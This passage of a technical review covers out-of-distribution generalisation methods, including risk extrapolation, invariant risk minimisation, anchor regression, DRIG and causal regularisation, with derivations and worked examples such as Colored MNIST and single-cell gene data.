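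V-REx loses the direct connection to a set of test domains. Doubling all the risks doubles their worst case over a fixed set of weights but quadruples their variance, so no such set can reproduce the V-REx objective. Replacing the variance with the standard deviation would restore the connection, because the objective would then have the form that Hu and colleagues derived for small changes in group proportions. For larger changes, the corresponding set includes negative weights.

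### When equal risks identify causes

Krueger and colleagues also prove that, under some conditions, equal risks force a predictor to use the causes of the label. They work with structural causal models, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and some independent noise. An intervention replaces one of these functions, for example by holding a variable at a fixed value. The theorems rest on three assumptions:

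- The inputs include all the direct causes of the label.
- The domains differ only through interventions on the inputs, so the label arises from its causes in the same way everywhere.
- The label is equally hard to predict at every input, even for someone who knows exactly how it arises.

One theorem covers linear models with normally distributed noise and squared error. For each input variable, there must be three domains that each fix it at a different value. If a linear predictor has equal risk in all these domains, its coefficients equal those in the equation that generates the label, with zero for every input that is not a direct cause of the label.

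To see why, suppose that some coefficients are wrong, and consider the wrongly weighted variable that comes last in the causal order. Holding it at a value $x$ does not affect the other wrongly weighted variables, so the risk is a quadratic function of $x$:

$$R(x)=\delta^2x^2+bx+c,$$

where $\delta$ is the error in that variable's coefficient. A quadratic takes any given value at most twice, so the risk cannot be the same at three different values of $x$. The coefficient must therefore have been right after all. The number of domains grows with the number of inputs: a model with 50 inputs needs 150 of these interventions.

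The other theorem allows any causal relationships and any predictor, but requires equal risk under every possible intervention on the inputs. The loss must be a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that only the true probabilities minimise it. Among predictors with equal risks, the one with the lowest risk then gives the label's true distribution given its causes, at every input. The assumption about difficulty ensures that this causal predictor has equal risks. Any other predictor differs from it at some input $x$ and does worse in the domain where an intervention holds the inputs at $x$. Because the theorem requires uncountably many domains, Krueger and colleagues offer it only as insight into how the method works.

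The coloured digits satisfy the three assumptions, since the domains differ only in how colour depends on the label. Two domains are enough here. If a rule has equal errors at flip rates of 10% and 20%, it has the same error at 50%, because error is linear in the flip rate. At 50%, colour carries no information about the label, and no rule can have an error below 25%. The shape rule has an error of 25%, so it is the best rule with equal risks.

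### Results on Colored MNIST

Krueger and colleagues trained neural networks on the full images, using the settings of Arjovsky and colleagues. The main comparison was with Arjovsky and colleagues' method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM). The greyscale oracle is a network given only greyscale images.

| Accuracy (%) | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
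| MM-REx | 72.4 | 66.1 |
| Group DRO | 88.9 | 22.3 |
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Greyscale oracle | 73.5 | 73.0 |

ERM and group DRO are close to the colour rule, but they also memorise some individual images, which raises their training accuracy above that rule's 85%. V-REx, IRM and MM-REx have accuracies close to the shape rule's 75%. The differences between these three are too small to rank them, because IRM's test accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.5 points across runs.

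Krueger and colleagues tuned the settings on the test set, as they acknowledge, which is a serious weakness in these results. When they tested V-REx on the DomainBed benchmark without such tuning, it performed only about as well as ERM. The table therefore shows that equalising risks can lead a network to ignore colour, but not that someone without access to the test domain would find settings that work.

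The timing of the penalty was critical. Krueger and colleagues got the best results by increasing it sharply after about 100 passes through the data. If the penalty is strong before the network has learned anything useful, it pushes the network towards giving the same answer for every image, which makes the risks equal across domains. If the increase comes too late, the network has memorised the training images and all its training risks are near zero, so the penalty has almost no effect. Group DRO had the same problem with the overfitted networks on Waterbirds. Krueger and colleagues suggest increasing the penalty when the network starts to overfit the training domains, which can be detected without test data. However, they based this rule on Colored MNIST runs and say that it needs testing on a different task.

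Three further variants of the dataset add covariate shift to the shift in colour. The first changes the balance between low and high digits across the training domains, and the second changes the mix of individual digits. The third uses two versions of red and two of green, and changes how often each version appears. V-REx did better than IRM on all three with the original settings.

To check that bad settings were not to blame for IRM's results, Krueger and colleagues tried 340 random combinations of settings at each level of shift. When the shift between training domains was large, no combination took IRM above 50% accuracy. V-REx did better, exceeding 50% in 4.4% of trials with class imbalance, 23.7% with digit imbalance and 2.0% with colour imbalance, but most combinations still failed. When the shift was small, IRM succeeded more often than V-REx, because V-REx more often learned a degenerate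 rule such as "the opposite of colour".

A small example from the paper helps to explain why equal risks can protect against covariate shift. A model has to guess whether a case is positive or negative, without any information about it. Missing a positive case incurs a loss of 4 and a false alarm a loss of 1. Positive cases make up 5% of the first training domain and 10% of the second. Always guessing "negative" gives risks of 0.2 and 0.4, and both ERM and group DRO choose it, but its risk rises to 4 in a domain where every case is positive. The only way to equalise the risks is to guess "positive" 80% of the time, which gives a risk of 0.8 whatever the share of positive cases. This protects against a change in that share, but it quadruples the risk in the first training domain and doubles it in the second.

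Krueger and colleagues also tested the method on simulated robot control, where V-REx outperformed IRM and ERM on two tasks. They gave the learner extra inputs that were copies of useful variables, multiplied by 1 in one training domain, by 2 in the other and by 3 in the test domain. The test shift is clearly a larger version of the training shift, but the distribution of a variable multiplied by 3 is not, in general, any weighted sum of its distributions when multiplied by 1 and by 2. Negative weights extend the straight line between two distributions, and changing a physical quantity often moves the distribution along a different path.

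### Domains with different noise

Equalising risks can select a worse predictor when some domains are harder than others for every predictor. Suppose that the digits have no colour, so that shape is the only clue, and that the labels are wrong 10% of the time in one training domain and 25% in the other. The shape rule is the best rule in both domains. Its MM-REx objective is 25% + 15%·$\alpha$, while a coin toss has an objective of 50% for every $\alpha$. Once $\alpha$ exceeds 5/3, the coin toss has the lower objective, although it is worse in both domains. The same happens with V-REx once $\beta$ exceeds about 116.

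This follows from the set of test domains. The training domains differ in their label noise, so the stretched set contains domains with even more noise. At $\alpha=5/3$ it includes one with 50% noise, where shape carries no information about the label. The method cannot distinguish a domain where the predictor could do better from one where no predictor could. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that it can therefore force a model to predict equally badly in every domain.

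In regression the result can be worse than useless caution, because the method may select the wrong variable. Krueger and colleagues analyse a model in which $X_1$ causes the label $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$:

$$Y=wX_1+N_Y,\qquad X_2=vY+N_2.$$

The predictor is $aX_1+bX_2$. Writing $\sigma_1^2$, $\sigma_Y^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ for the variances of $X_1$, $N_Y$ and $N_2$, its mean squared error is

$$\bigl(a+w(bv-1)\bigr)^2\sigma_1^2+(bv-1)^2\sigma_Y^2+b^2\sigma_2^2.$$

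If only $\sigma_2^2$ differs between domains, the risks are equal only when its coefficient is zero, so $b=0$. The lowest risk then has $a=w$, which is the causal predictor. If only $\sigma_Y^2$ differs, equal risks require $bv=1$, and the lowest risk then has $a=0$. This predictor uses only the effect $X_2$ and not the cause, so it fails when the relation between $Y$ and $X_2$ changes.

Experiments with ten-dimensional versions of $X_1$ and $X_2$ matched this analysis. The weights on the non-causal variables should ideally be zero. In one set-up where the label noise varied, the average squared error of these weights was 19.2 for REx and 0.10 for IRM. When the noise in the effects varied instead, the errors were 0.008 for REx and 0.001 for IRM.

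Krueger and colleagues tried to correct for the noise by subtracting the label variance in each domain from that domain's risk. This did not solve the problem, and in one set-up with constant label noise it raised the error in the causal weights from 0.001 to 0.816. Label variance is a poor measure of noise because it also includes the variation that the inputs can predict.

### Invariant risk minimisation and the limits of both methods

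IRM learns a representation of the input for which the same final classifier is optimal in every training domain. Under squared loss, this means the average label for a given representation must be the same in every domain, but the risks may differ. IRM can therefore handle regression noise that varies between domains, whereas REx is more robust to covariate shift.

IRM's advantage does not extend to the greyscale digits with 10% and 25% label noise. Changing how often binary labels are wrong also changes the average label for a given shape, so under squared loss, shape no longer satisfies IRM's condition either.

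The exact IRM problem is hard to solve, so Arjovsky and colleagues use a penalty that is zero when scaling the predictor's output slightly up or down would not lower the risk in any training domain. Kamath and colleagues show that this condition is too weak, using the two-bit example with a shape error of 10% and training flip rates of 20% and 25%. A predictor that still uses colour meets the condition and has a lower training loss than the invariant predictor. At a flip rate of 90%, its squared loss is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for the invariant predictor. More training domains of this kind would not help, because a predictor that meets the condition at two flip rates meets it at every flip rate.

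Having too few domains limits both methods. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study a model in which the label has a fixed relation to some features, but its relation to $d_e$ others, the environmental features, changes between domains. They assume unlimited data from each domain, so only the number of domains is limited. If the inputs are a linear function of the features and the learner uses a linear representation, IRM recovers the invariant predictor when there are more than $d_e$ training domains, except in degenerate cases. With $d_e$ or fewer domains, and linearly independent means for the environmental features, some predictor that uses those features also satisfies IRM's condition and has lower risk than the invariant predictor.

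Many changing features can combine into one that appears stable. Each training domain imposes one equation on the combination, and $d_e$ changing features give $d_e$ coefficients to choose, so a solution exists if there are few enough domains. For V-REx, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a combination of environmental features with exactly the same error rate in every training domain, which makes the variance penalty zero for any value of $\beta$. If the combined feature is informative enough, it also has a lower error than the invariant predictor, so V-REx selects it. With 100 changing features, 100 training domains may therefore not be enough. The linear theorem of Krueger and colleagues avoids this problem by assuming three interventions on every input.

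When the inputs are a non-linear function of the features, having more than $d_e$ training domains does not guarantee that a predictor that scores well in training is invariant. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features near the training domains and switches to the ERM solution elsewhere. With 100 environmental features, one version of this predictor differs from the invariant one on fewer than four in a million training inputs, so the variance of its risks is negligible. In a domain far enough from all the training domains, it behaves almost entirely like the ERM solution, and if the environmental correlations reverse strongly enough, it is wrong more than 97% of the time. They prove that such a predictor exists and scores well on both objectives, but not that training a neural network would find it.

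*Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld et al., 2021) extends the linear model to environmental features whose covariances vary at random between domains. This variation helps a learner distinguish environmental features from invariant ones. IRM still has no guarantee with $d_e$ domains or fewer, because it compares only average labels. An algorithm that matches feature covariances, using a fresh group of domains at each stage, needs a number of domains that grows only logarithmically with $d_e$. It needs fewer domains because of the added assumption about how domains vary, not because of a larger $\alpha$ or a heavier penalty.

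## Enlarging the shifts seen in training

If one hospital's patients are on average five years older than another's, a third hospital's might be fifteen years older. Weighted sums of the first two age distributions may look nothing like the third, even with negative weights. An alternative is to describe each domain by a few numbers, such as the means of its variables and how strongly they vary together, and to let these numbers differ in the same directions as between the training domains, but by larger amounts.

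The methods below do this for regression with squared error and a linear predictor, which multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the results. The risk of such a predictor depends only on the averages of the variables' squares and products, so it is the same in any two domains where these averages match.

### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019), in *Anchor regression*, start from an "anchor" $A$, a variable that nothing else in the system influences. It usually records where an observation comes from, such as the hospital, the day or the experimental batch. The inputs $X$, the label $Y$ and any hidden variables $H$ follow linear equations:

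$$\begin{pmatrix}X\\Y\\H\end{pmatrix}=B\begin{pmatrix}X\\Y\\H\end{pmatrix}+\varepsilon+MA.$$

The matrix $B$ holds the effects of the variables on one another, $\varepsilon$ is noise independent of the anchor, and $M$ describes how the anchor shifts each variable. A test domain has the same $B$ and noise, but a new shift $v$ replaces $MA$.

Let $r=Y-b^\top X$ be the residual of a predictor with coefficients $b$, and let $P_A r$ be the part of it that a linear function of the anchor can predict. If the anchor is simply the domain's label, $P_A r$ is the average residual in each domain. With all variables centred at zero, anchor regression minimises

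$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(r-P_A r)^2\bigr]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(P_A r)^2\bigr].$$

Setting $\gamma=1$ gives ordinary least squares on the pooled data, which is ERM for squared error. A larger $\gamma$ penalises predictors that are systematically too high in some domains and too low in others.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that this objective equals the highest mean squared error over all shifts $v$ with

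$$vv^\top\preceq\gamma\,M\,\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]\,M^\top.$$

Here $P\preceq Q$ means that $Q-P$ is positive semidefinite, so $u^\top P u\le u^\top Q u$ for every vector $u$. The squared size of the new shift in any direction is therefore at most $\gamma$ times the average squared size of the training shifts in that direction.

The proof starts from the linearity of the equations, which makes the residual in a test domain $w^\top(\varepsilon+v)$ for some vector $w$ that depends on $b$. The noise has mean zero and is independent of the shift, so the risk is $\mathbb{E}[(w^\top\varepsilon)^2]+(w^\top v)^2$. Only the second term depends on the shift, and the constraint limits it to $\gamma\,w^\top M\,\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]\,M^\top w$, which is the penalty term. Some shift in the set reaches this limit.

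In one of their examples, $A$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, $X=A+H+\varepsilon_X$ and $Y=X+2H+\varepsilon_Y$, where $H$ and both noises are standard normal. The hidden variable $H$ raises both $X$ and $Y$, so least squares overestimates the true effect of $X$ on $Y$, which is 1. The errors below follow from these equations with $A$ replaced by a fixed shift.

| $\gamma$ | Coefficient | Error, no shift | Error, shift 1 (as in training) | Error, shift $\sqrt5$ | Error, shift 4 |
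|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 | 19.00 |
| 1 (least squares) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 3.67 | 5.44 | 10.33 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.10 | 4.43 | 5.33 |
| ∞ (causal effect) | 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

With $\gamma=5$, the guarantee covers shifts up to $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$ times the training shift. The causal coefficient has the same error for every shift, but it becomes the better choice only beyond a shift of about 3.5.

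The set can also include shifts in the label or the hidden variables, if the anchor moved them in training. The causal effect may then be the wrong target. When Rothenhäusler and colleagues simulated shifts in a hidden cause, the causal coefficient did worse than ordinary least squares at every shift size they plotted.

### Adding changes in variance

In anchor regression's model, domains differ only in their means. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, let the whole distribution of the noise differ between domains, while the effects in $B$ stay fixed. Their method is called Distributional Robustness via Invariant Gradients (DRIG). It needs a reference domain, numbered 0, whose noise is the smallest in every direction: $S^0\preceq S^e$ for every domain $e$, where $S^e=\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon^e\varepsilon^{e\top}]$. With fixed domain weights $\omega_e$ that sum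 to one, DRIG minimises

$$R_0(b)+\gamma\sum_e\omega_e\bigl(R_e(b)-R_0(b)\bigr).$$

This equals the highest risk over all test domains whose noise $v$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[vv^\top]\preceq S^0+\gamma\sum_e\omega_e\,(S^e-S^0).$$

The objective is an affine combination of the training risks, and for a large enough $\gamma$ the reference domain has a negative weight. Risk extrapolation lets the adversary choose which domains get negative weights, whereas in DRIG the negative weight is always on the reference domain. The condition on the noise ensures that the right-hand side is the second-moment matrix of some noise distribution.

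In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, there is a reference domain and a second domain in which $X$ receives an extra shift with mean 0.5 and variance 1. The shift's mean square is 1.25, of which the mean contributes 0.25. With $\gamma=5$ and equal weights, their formulas imply that DRIG protects against shifts with a mean square of up to 3.125, but anchor regression only up to 1.125, because it enlarges only the part that comes from the mean. The two methods coincide if the domains differ only in their means. If one domain has the largest noise in every direction, group DRO protects against noise up to that domain's level.

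### Causal regularisation

Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, require neither a reference domain nor a linear causal model. They work with two training domains and the second moments of the observed variables:

$$M_e=\begin{pmatrix}G_e&Z_e\\Z_e^\top&S_e\end{pmatrix},\qquad G_e=\mathbb{E}[XX^\top],\quad Z_e=\mathbb{E}[XY],\quad S_e=\mathbb{E}[Y^2].$$

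(From here on, $S_e$ refers to the label and not to the noise.) The only assumption about the data is that these moments are finite, apart from a technical condition that makes the solution unique. The risk of a predictor with coefficients $\beta$ is then

$$R_e(\beta)=S_e-2\beta^\top Z_e+\beta^\top G_e\beta.$$

Write $M_+$ and $R_+$ for the sums over the two domains, and $M_\Delta$ and $R_\Delta$ for the first domain minus the second. The risk difference $R_\Delta$ measures how performance changes from one domain to the other. Its gradient is zero where $G_\Delta\beta=Z_\Delta$. Call a solution $\beta^\star$, so that

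$$R_\Delta(\beta)=(\beta-\beta^\star)^\top G_\Delta(\beta-\beta^\star)+R_\Delta(\beta^\star).$$

This function need not have a minimum. If one input varies more in the first domain and another varies more in the second, $R_\Delta$ can curve upwards in one direction and downwards in another. Berarducci and colleagues therefore keep the eigenvectors of $G_\Delta$ but replace its eigenvalues with their absolute values. This gives a positive semidefinite matrix $G_\Delta^+$ and the convexified risk difference

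$$R_\Delta^+(\beta)=(\beta-\beta^\star)^\top G_\Delta^+(\beta-\beta^\star).$$

It guards against a difference in either direction. When multiplied out, it has the same form as a risk, with a moment matrix $M_\Delta^+$ whose entries are $G_\Delta^+$, $G_\Delta^+\beta^\star$ and $\beta^{\star\top}G_\Delta^+\beta^\star$.

The set of test domains is

$$\mathcal{C}_\gamma=\bigl\{P:\;M_P\preceq\tfrac12M_++\tfrac{\gamma}{2}M_\Delta^+\bigr\},$$

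and the worst risk over it is

$$\sup_{P\in\mathcal{C}_\gamma}R_P(\beta)=\tfrac12R_+(\beta)+\tfrac{\gamma}{2}R_\Delta^+(\beta).$$

To see why, put the vector $(\beta,-1)$ on both sides of the matrix inequality. The left side becomes the risk and the right side becomes the formula, which is therefore an upper bound. A normal distribution with mean zero and the largest allowed moment matrix reaches it. Minimising the formula gives the estimator

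$$\beta_\gamma=(G_++\gamma G_\Delta^+)^{-1}(Z_++\gamma G_\Delta^+\beta^\star).$$

At $\gamma=0$ this is least squares with the two domains weighted equally. (Anchor regression and DRIG reduce to pooled least squares at $\gamma=1$.) As $\gamma$ grows, the estimate approaches $\beta^\star$.

The limit has a causal meaning only under further conditions. The average label given its direct causes must be the same linear function in every domain, and the average product of each input with the remaining error must also stay the same. If $G_\Delta$ is also invertible, $\beta^\star$ contains the causal coefficients. In one simulation, Berarducci and colleagues broke these conditions by shifting the label directly. The causal coefficients were 1 and 0, but the limit was 0.44 and −0.92, with the larger coefficient in magnitude on a variable that the label causes.

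### When a negative weight describes a real domain

An example with one input shows how this relates to negative weights. The link is derived here and does not come from the papers.

| | $\mathbb{E}[X^2]$ | $\mathbb{E}[XY]$ | $\mathbb{E}[Y^2]$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First domain | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Second domain | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Difference | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The differences give $\beta^\star=3/3=1$, and the sums give

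$$\beta_\gamma=\frac{7+3\gamma}{5+3\gamma},$$

which is 1.4 at $\gamma=0$, 1.1 at $\gamma=5$ and 1 in the limit.

Three times the first domain minus twice the second, $3p_1-2p_2$, has moments $\mathbb{E}[X^2]=12-2=10$, $\mathbb{E}[XY]=15-4=11$ and $\mathbb{E}[Y^2]=24-10=14$. Least squares on these moments gives $11/10=1.1$, the same estimate as $\gamma=5$. Because $10\times14$ exceeds $11^2$, a normal distribution with exactly these moments exists. The weighted sum may still give some events a negative "probability", but a linear predictor has the same squared error on it as on that normal distribution.

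In general, the weights $(1+\gamma)/2$ and $(1-\gamma)/2$ give the moment matrix

$$\tfrac{1+\gamma}{2}M_1+\tfrac{1-\gamma}{2}M_2=\tfrac12M_++\tfrac{\gamma}{2}M_\Delta.$$

If $M_\Delta$ is positive semidefinite, this is the moment matrix of some distribution for every $\gamma\ge0$. In that case $R_\Delta$ and $R_\Delta^+$ differ only by a constant, so least squares on the combination gives $\beta_\gamma$. Otherwise, it stops being the moment matrix of a distribution once $\gamma$ is large enough. For $0\le\gamma\le1$, both weights are non-negative and the combination is an ordinary mixture. For $\gamma>1$, MM-REx with $\alpha=(\gamma-1)/2$ gives the same estimate.

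In both domains of the example, we can write the label as $Y=X+U$, where $\mathbb{E}[XU]=1$ and $\mathbb{E}[U^2]=2$. The domains differ only in the mean square of $X$, which is 3 higher in the first than in the second. At $\gamma=5$ it is 9 higher than in the second, so the shift has the same direction and three times the mean square. In that enlarged domain, the estimate 1.1 has an error of 1.9, compared with 2.8 for the pooled estimate of 1.4.

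If $\mathbb{E}[Y^2]$ in the first domain were 7 instead of 8, the estimates would not change, since they do not depend on that number. But the difference matrix would no longer be positive semidefinite. The weights 3 and −2 would give $\mathbb{E}[Y^2]=11$, and the squared error of the estimate 1.1 would come out as −1.1, which is impossible. Causal regularisation avoids this problem because the upper limit of $\mathcal{C}_\gamma$ is always a valid moment matrix. In this example, its worst-case error at $\gamma=5$ would be 1.4.

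### The coloured digits as a regression

The two-bit version of the coloured digits shows how much depends on which moments differ. Shape, colour and label are each coded as +1 or −1, and the sign of a linear predictor's output is its predicted label. The results in this subsection are this report's own calculations.

All three variables average zero in both training domains, so every linear predictor has an average residual of zero in each. The anchor regression penalty is therefore zero, and the method relies on colour for any $\gamma$. DRIG's guarantee does not apply either, because neither domain's moment matrix is larger than the other in every direction. Every variable's mean square is 1 in both domains, and only the mean products involving colour differ.

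Causal regularisation does detect the difference. The coefficients on shape and colour are in the ratio

$$(1.02+0.5\gamma+0.02\gamma^2):2.1,$$

so the answer switches from colour to shape at $\gamma=2$. The corresponding weights are 1.5 and −0.5, and MM-REx switches at the same point, $\alpha=0.5$. The test domain with a flip rate of 90% belongs to $\mathcal{C}_\gamma$ once $\gamma$ reaches 15.

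However, the limit $\beta^\star$ puts a coefficient of 2 on shape and 0 on colour. Its yes-or-no answers are right 75% of the time, but in every domain its squared error is three times that of always predicting zero. This happens because $\mathcal{C}_\gamma$ allows $\mathbb{E}[Y^2]$ to rise to $1+0.2\gamma$, whereas labels of +1 and −1 have a mean square of 1. Every distribution in the set is genuine, but many have labels that cannot occur in this problem.

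### Single cells and a light tunnel

Shen et al. and Berarducci et al. both used a dataset of gene activity in single human retinal cells, in which experimenters had disrupted one gene at a time. The task is to predict one gene's activity from that of nine others.

Shen and colleagues trained on 11,485 undisturbed cells and ten domains, each with a different gene disrupted. They tested on domains where a gene outside these ten was disrupted, selecting from hundreds the 50 where least squares on undisturbed cells did worst. DRIG's worst error fell as $\gamma$ increased and levelled off above about 5, and DRIG generally did better than anchor regression and group DRO. This is a fair test of protection against large shifts, but it does not measure any accuracy lost on the other domains.

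Berarducci and colleagues tested on all 417 unseen domains. They trained on 11,485 undisturbed cells and 1,120 cells in which one of four predictor genes had been disrupted. Cross-validation selected $\gamma=1.93$. With this value, ordinary least squares had lower error than causal regularisation in 75.3% of the test domains. Most differences were small, but causal regularisation had larger gains in a minority of domains. This result does not contradict DRIG's, because a worst-case method may well do slightly worse in most domains and clearly better in a few.

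They classified 121 of the test domains as lying in $\mathcal{C}_0$ and another 77 as in $\mathcal{C}_\gamma$ but not in $\mathcal{C}_0$. The remaining 219, more than half, were outside $\mathcal{C}_\gamma$, so the guarantee does not cover them.

With only 100 cells from each training domain, the result reversed. Least squares was better in 95 of the 417 domains (22.8%), and causal regularisation substantially reduced some of the largest errors. But cross-validation had selected $\gamma=0.28$, which would correspond to an ordinary mixture with weights of 0.64 and 0.36 if the moment difference were positive semidefinite. The improvement is therefore weak evidence for extrapolation. Berarducci and colleagues attribute it partly to the instability of least squares in small samples.

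Their other experiment used a light tunnel, a physical apparatus with a lamp, polarisers and sensors, whose causal structure is known. The label was the infrared intensity at one sensor, and five of the 17 inputs directly cause it. The data covered 53 domains with 1,000 observations each, and every pair of domains was a separate training problem, 1,378 in all. They represented each input by three functions of it to allow for curved relationships.

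Cross-validation chose $\gamma=0$ for 521 pairs, which makes the method identical to least squares. For the other 857 pairs, Berarducci and colleagues tested which inputs had a statistically significant role in the predictor:

| Average over 857 pairs | Least squares | Causal regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of direct causes detected | 0.647 | 0.637 |
| Share of other inputs correctly left out | 0.641 | 0.681 |
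| Share of detected inputs that are direct causes | 0.440 | 0.475 |

The number of false detections among the 12 other inputs fell from about 4.3 to 3.8. Berarducci and colleagues report a p-value of about $10^{-12}$ for the second row, but each domain appears in 52 pairs, so the pairs are not independent and the p-value overstates the evidence. The experiment measures how well the method finds causes, not how well it predicts in an unseen domain.

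### Where the guarantees stop

The guarantees depend on the predictor being linear. The risk of a neural network is not a function of the second moments of its inputs, so a limit on those moments does not limit the risk. The mathematics still holds when nonlinear functions of the inputs are used, as in the light tunnel, but $\mathcal{C}_\gamma$ then restricts the moments of those functions, which are harder to relate to a real shift. Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* that DRIG's training objective works with any predictor, but its worst-case theorem covers only linear predictors in linear structural models.

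Non-linear versions may still work in practice. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, combined anchor regression's penalty with boosted decision trees and applied both the linear and the tree version to 400,000 patients from nine intensive care databases. The penalty improved predictions on unseen databases, especially those least like the training data. They have no guarantee for the trees at any finite $\gamma$. A tree's prediction is constant outside the range of its training inputs, which limits how wrong it can be but also stops it from following a trend.

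Having few domains limits which shifts a method can enlarge. Two domains provide a single difference in means, so anchor regression has only one constraint, however many inputs there are. Berarducci and colleagues simulated two inputs, each shifted in a different domain, and found that causal regularisation approached the causal coefficients but anchor regression did not. Differences in second moments contain more information, but no value of $\gamma$ enlarges a shift in a direction where the training domains do not differ. If the domains differ only slightly, the estimate of $\beta^\star$ is unreliable.

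A change in how the label arises can put a domain outside $\mathcal{C}_\gamma$ for every $\gamma$. Suppose the relation in the one-input example reverses to $Y=-X+U$, with $\mathbb{E}[X^2]=4$ and the same averages for $U$ as before. The estimate 1.1 then has an error of 15.4, whereas its largest error over $\mathcal{C}_5$ is 1.9. Increasing $\gamma$ cannot bring this domain into the set, because the coefficient 1 has an error of 14 here but at most 2 in every domain of every $\mathcal{C}_\gamma$. Anchor regression and DRIG exclude such reversals by assuming that $B$ is fixed. Causal regularisation makes no such assumption about the data, but its users must still assume that the next domain lies in $\mathcal{C}_\gamma$.

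The training domains also cannot determine how large $\gamma$ should be. Berarducci and colleagues choose it by minimising the convexified risk difference on held-out data from the same two domains. With unlimited data, this difference keeps falling as the estimate approaches $\beta^\star$, so the procedure would always select the largest candidate $\gamma$. It did so in two of their simulations, where the largest candidate was 30. The chosen value therefore reflects how precisely $\beta^\star$ can be estimated from the data, not how far the next domain will be from the training domains.

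Rothenhäusler and colleagues instead hold out whole levels of the anchor, such as entire days, and choose the $\gamma$ that minimises a high percentile of the error across those levels. They illustrate this with 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington. A $\gamma$ of about 2 gave the lowest 90th percentile of daily error, 10% below that of least squares. The 10% figure is somewhat optimistic because they picked the best $\gamma$ on the test data. The procedure relies on future days differing from one another in much the same way as past days.

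Shen and colleagues state that without any test data, the user must set $\gamma$ from knowledge of the subject. Unlabelled inputs from the test domain can help, and a variant of DRIG sets its weights and $\gamma$ to match their second moments. In the one-input example, observing $\mathbb{E}[X^2]=10$ in the new domain would suggest $\gamma=5$. But the reversed relation above has $\mathbb{E}[X^2]=4$, the same as in the first training domain, so the user could not detect the reversal from the inputs alone.

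## Shifts in directions the training domains never varied

Suppose that the next batch of coloured digits is smudged, so that shape matches the label only 40% of the time instead of 75%. The shape rule is then wrong 60% of the time. No weighted sum of the two training domains describes this batch. Shape matches the label with probability 0.75 in both, so in any weighted sum the figure is

$$0.75\,\lambda+0.75\,(1-\lambda)=0.75,$$

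however negative one of the weights becomes. Risk extrapolation therefore gives the shape rule a worst-case error of 25% for every $\alpha$.

Scaling up the training shifts cannot produce a shift in a direction where the training domains never varied, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. Several models can fit the training data equally well and still give different risks in a new domain that shifts in that direction.

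### Two explanations of the same data

Consider predicting how long patients stay in hospital from their age $X_1$ and the dose of a drug $X_2$, both measured in suitable units from a typical value. Two training hospitals treat patients of different ages but prescribe the drug by the same guideline. In both hospitals

$$Y=X_1+X_2+\varepsilon,$$

where $X_1$, $X_2$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent, and $X_2$ and $\varepsilon$ have mean zero and variance one. At least two explanations fit:

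- The drug lengthens the stay by one unit for each unit of dose.
- The drug shortens the stay by one unit for each unit of dose, but doctors give higher doses to sicker patients, whose illness adds two units to the stay for each unit of dose.

The two explanations imply the same distribution in both hospitals, so no amount of data from those hospitals can show which is correct. If doctors in a third hospital give every patient $v$ units more than the guideline, the average stay rises by $v$ under the first explanation and falls by $v$ under the second. The predictor $X_1+X_2$ then has a mean squared error of 1 under the first explanation and $1+4v^2$ under the second.

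None of the methods so far protects against the second case. The predictor $X_1+X_2$ has the lowest attainable risk in each training hospital, and its risk is the same in both. ERM, group DRO, risk extrapolation with any $\alpha$ and anchor regression with any $\gamma$ all return it.

### The additive-shift model

Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, analyse this situation for linear models. In domain $e$, the inputs and the label follow

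$$X_e=A_e+\eta,\qquad Y_e=\beta^{\star\top}X_e+\xi.$$

The shift $A_e$ is independent of the noise terms $\eta$ and $\xi$ and is the only thing that changes between domains. The two noise terms may be correlated, which allows for hidden causes such as the severity of an illness. One training domain is a reference with no shift, though an appendix shows how to drop this assumption. The model excludes shifts that act directly on the label or on a hidden cause.

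The user sets a limit on the test shift in the form of a matrix $M_{\text{test}}$, with $\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]\preceq M_{\text{test}}$. Anchor regression fits this pattern, with $M_{\text{test}}$ equal to $\gamma$ times the average squared training shift. The robust risk of a predictor $\beta$ is its highest mean squared error over all allowed shifts. If $R_0$ is its risk in the reference domain,

$$R_{\text{rob}}(\beta)=R_0(\beta)+(\beta^\star-\beta)^\top M_{\text{test}}\,(\beta^\star-\beta).$$

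Training data determine the first term. The second depends on the true coefficients $\beta^\star$, which the data may leave open.

To see how much they leave open, compare the average product of inputs and label in domain $e$ with that in the reference domain:

$$\mathbb{E}[X_eY_e]-\mathbb{E}[X_0Y_0]=\mathbb{E}[A_eA_e^\top]\,\beta^\star.$$

This fixes $\beta^\star$ only within the space $\mathcal{S}$ spanned by the training shifts. Let $a$ be any vector at right angles to $\mathcal{S}$. Since $a^\top A_e=0$ in every training domain, we can add $a$ to the coefficients and compensate in the noise:

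$$Y_e=(\beta^\star+a)^\top X_e+(\xi-a^\top\eta).$$

Kostin and colleagues call two models observationally equivalent if they imply the same means, variances and covariances of inputs and label in every training domain. The two explanations of the hospital data are equivalent in this sense. Their coefficients on dose are 1 and −1, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the age direction in this example.

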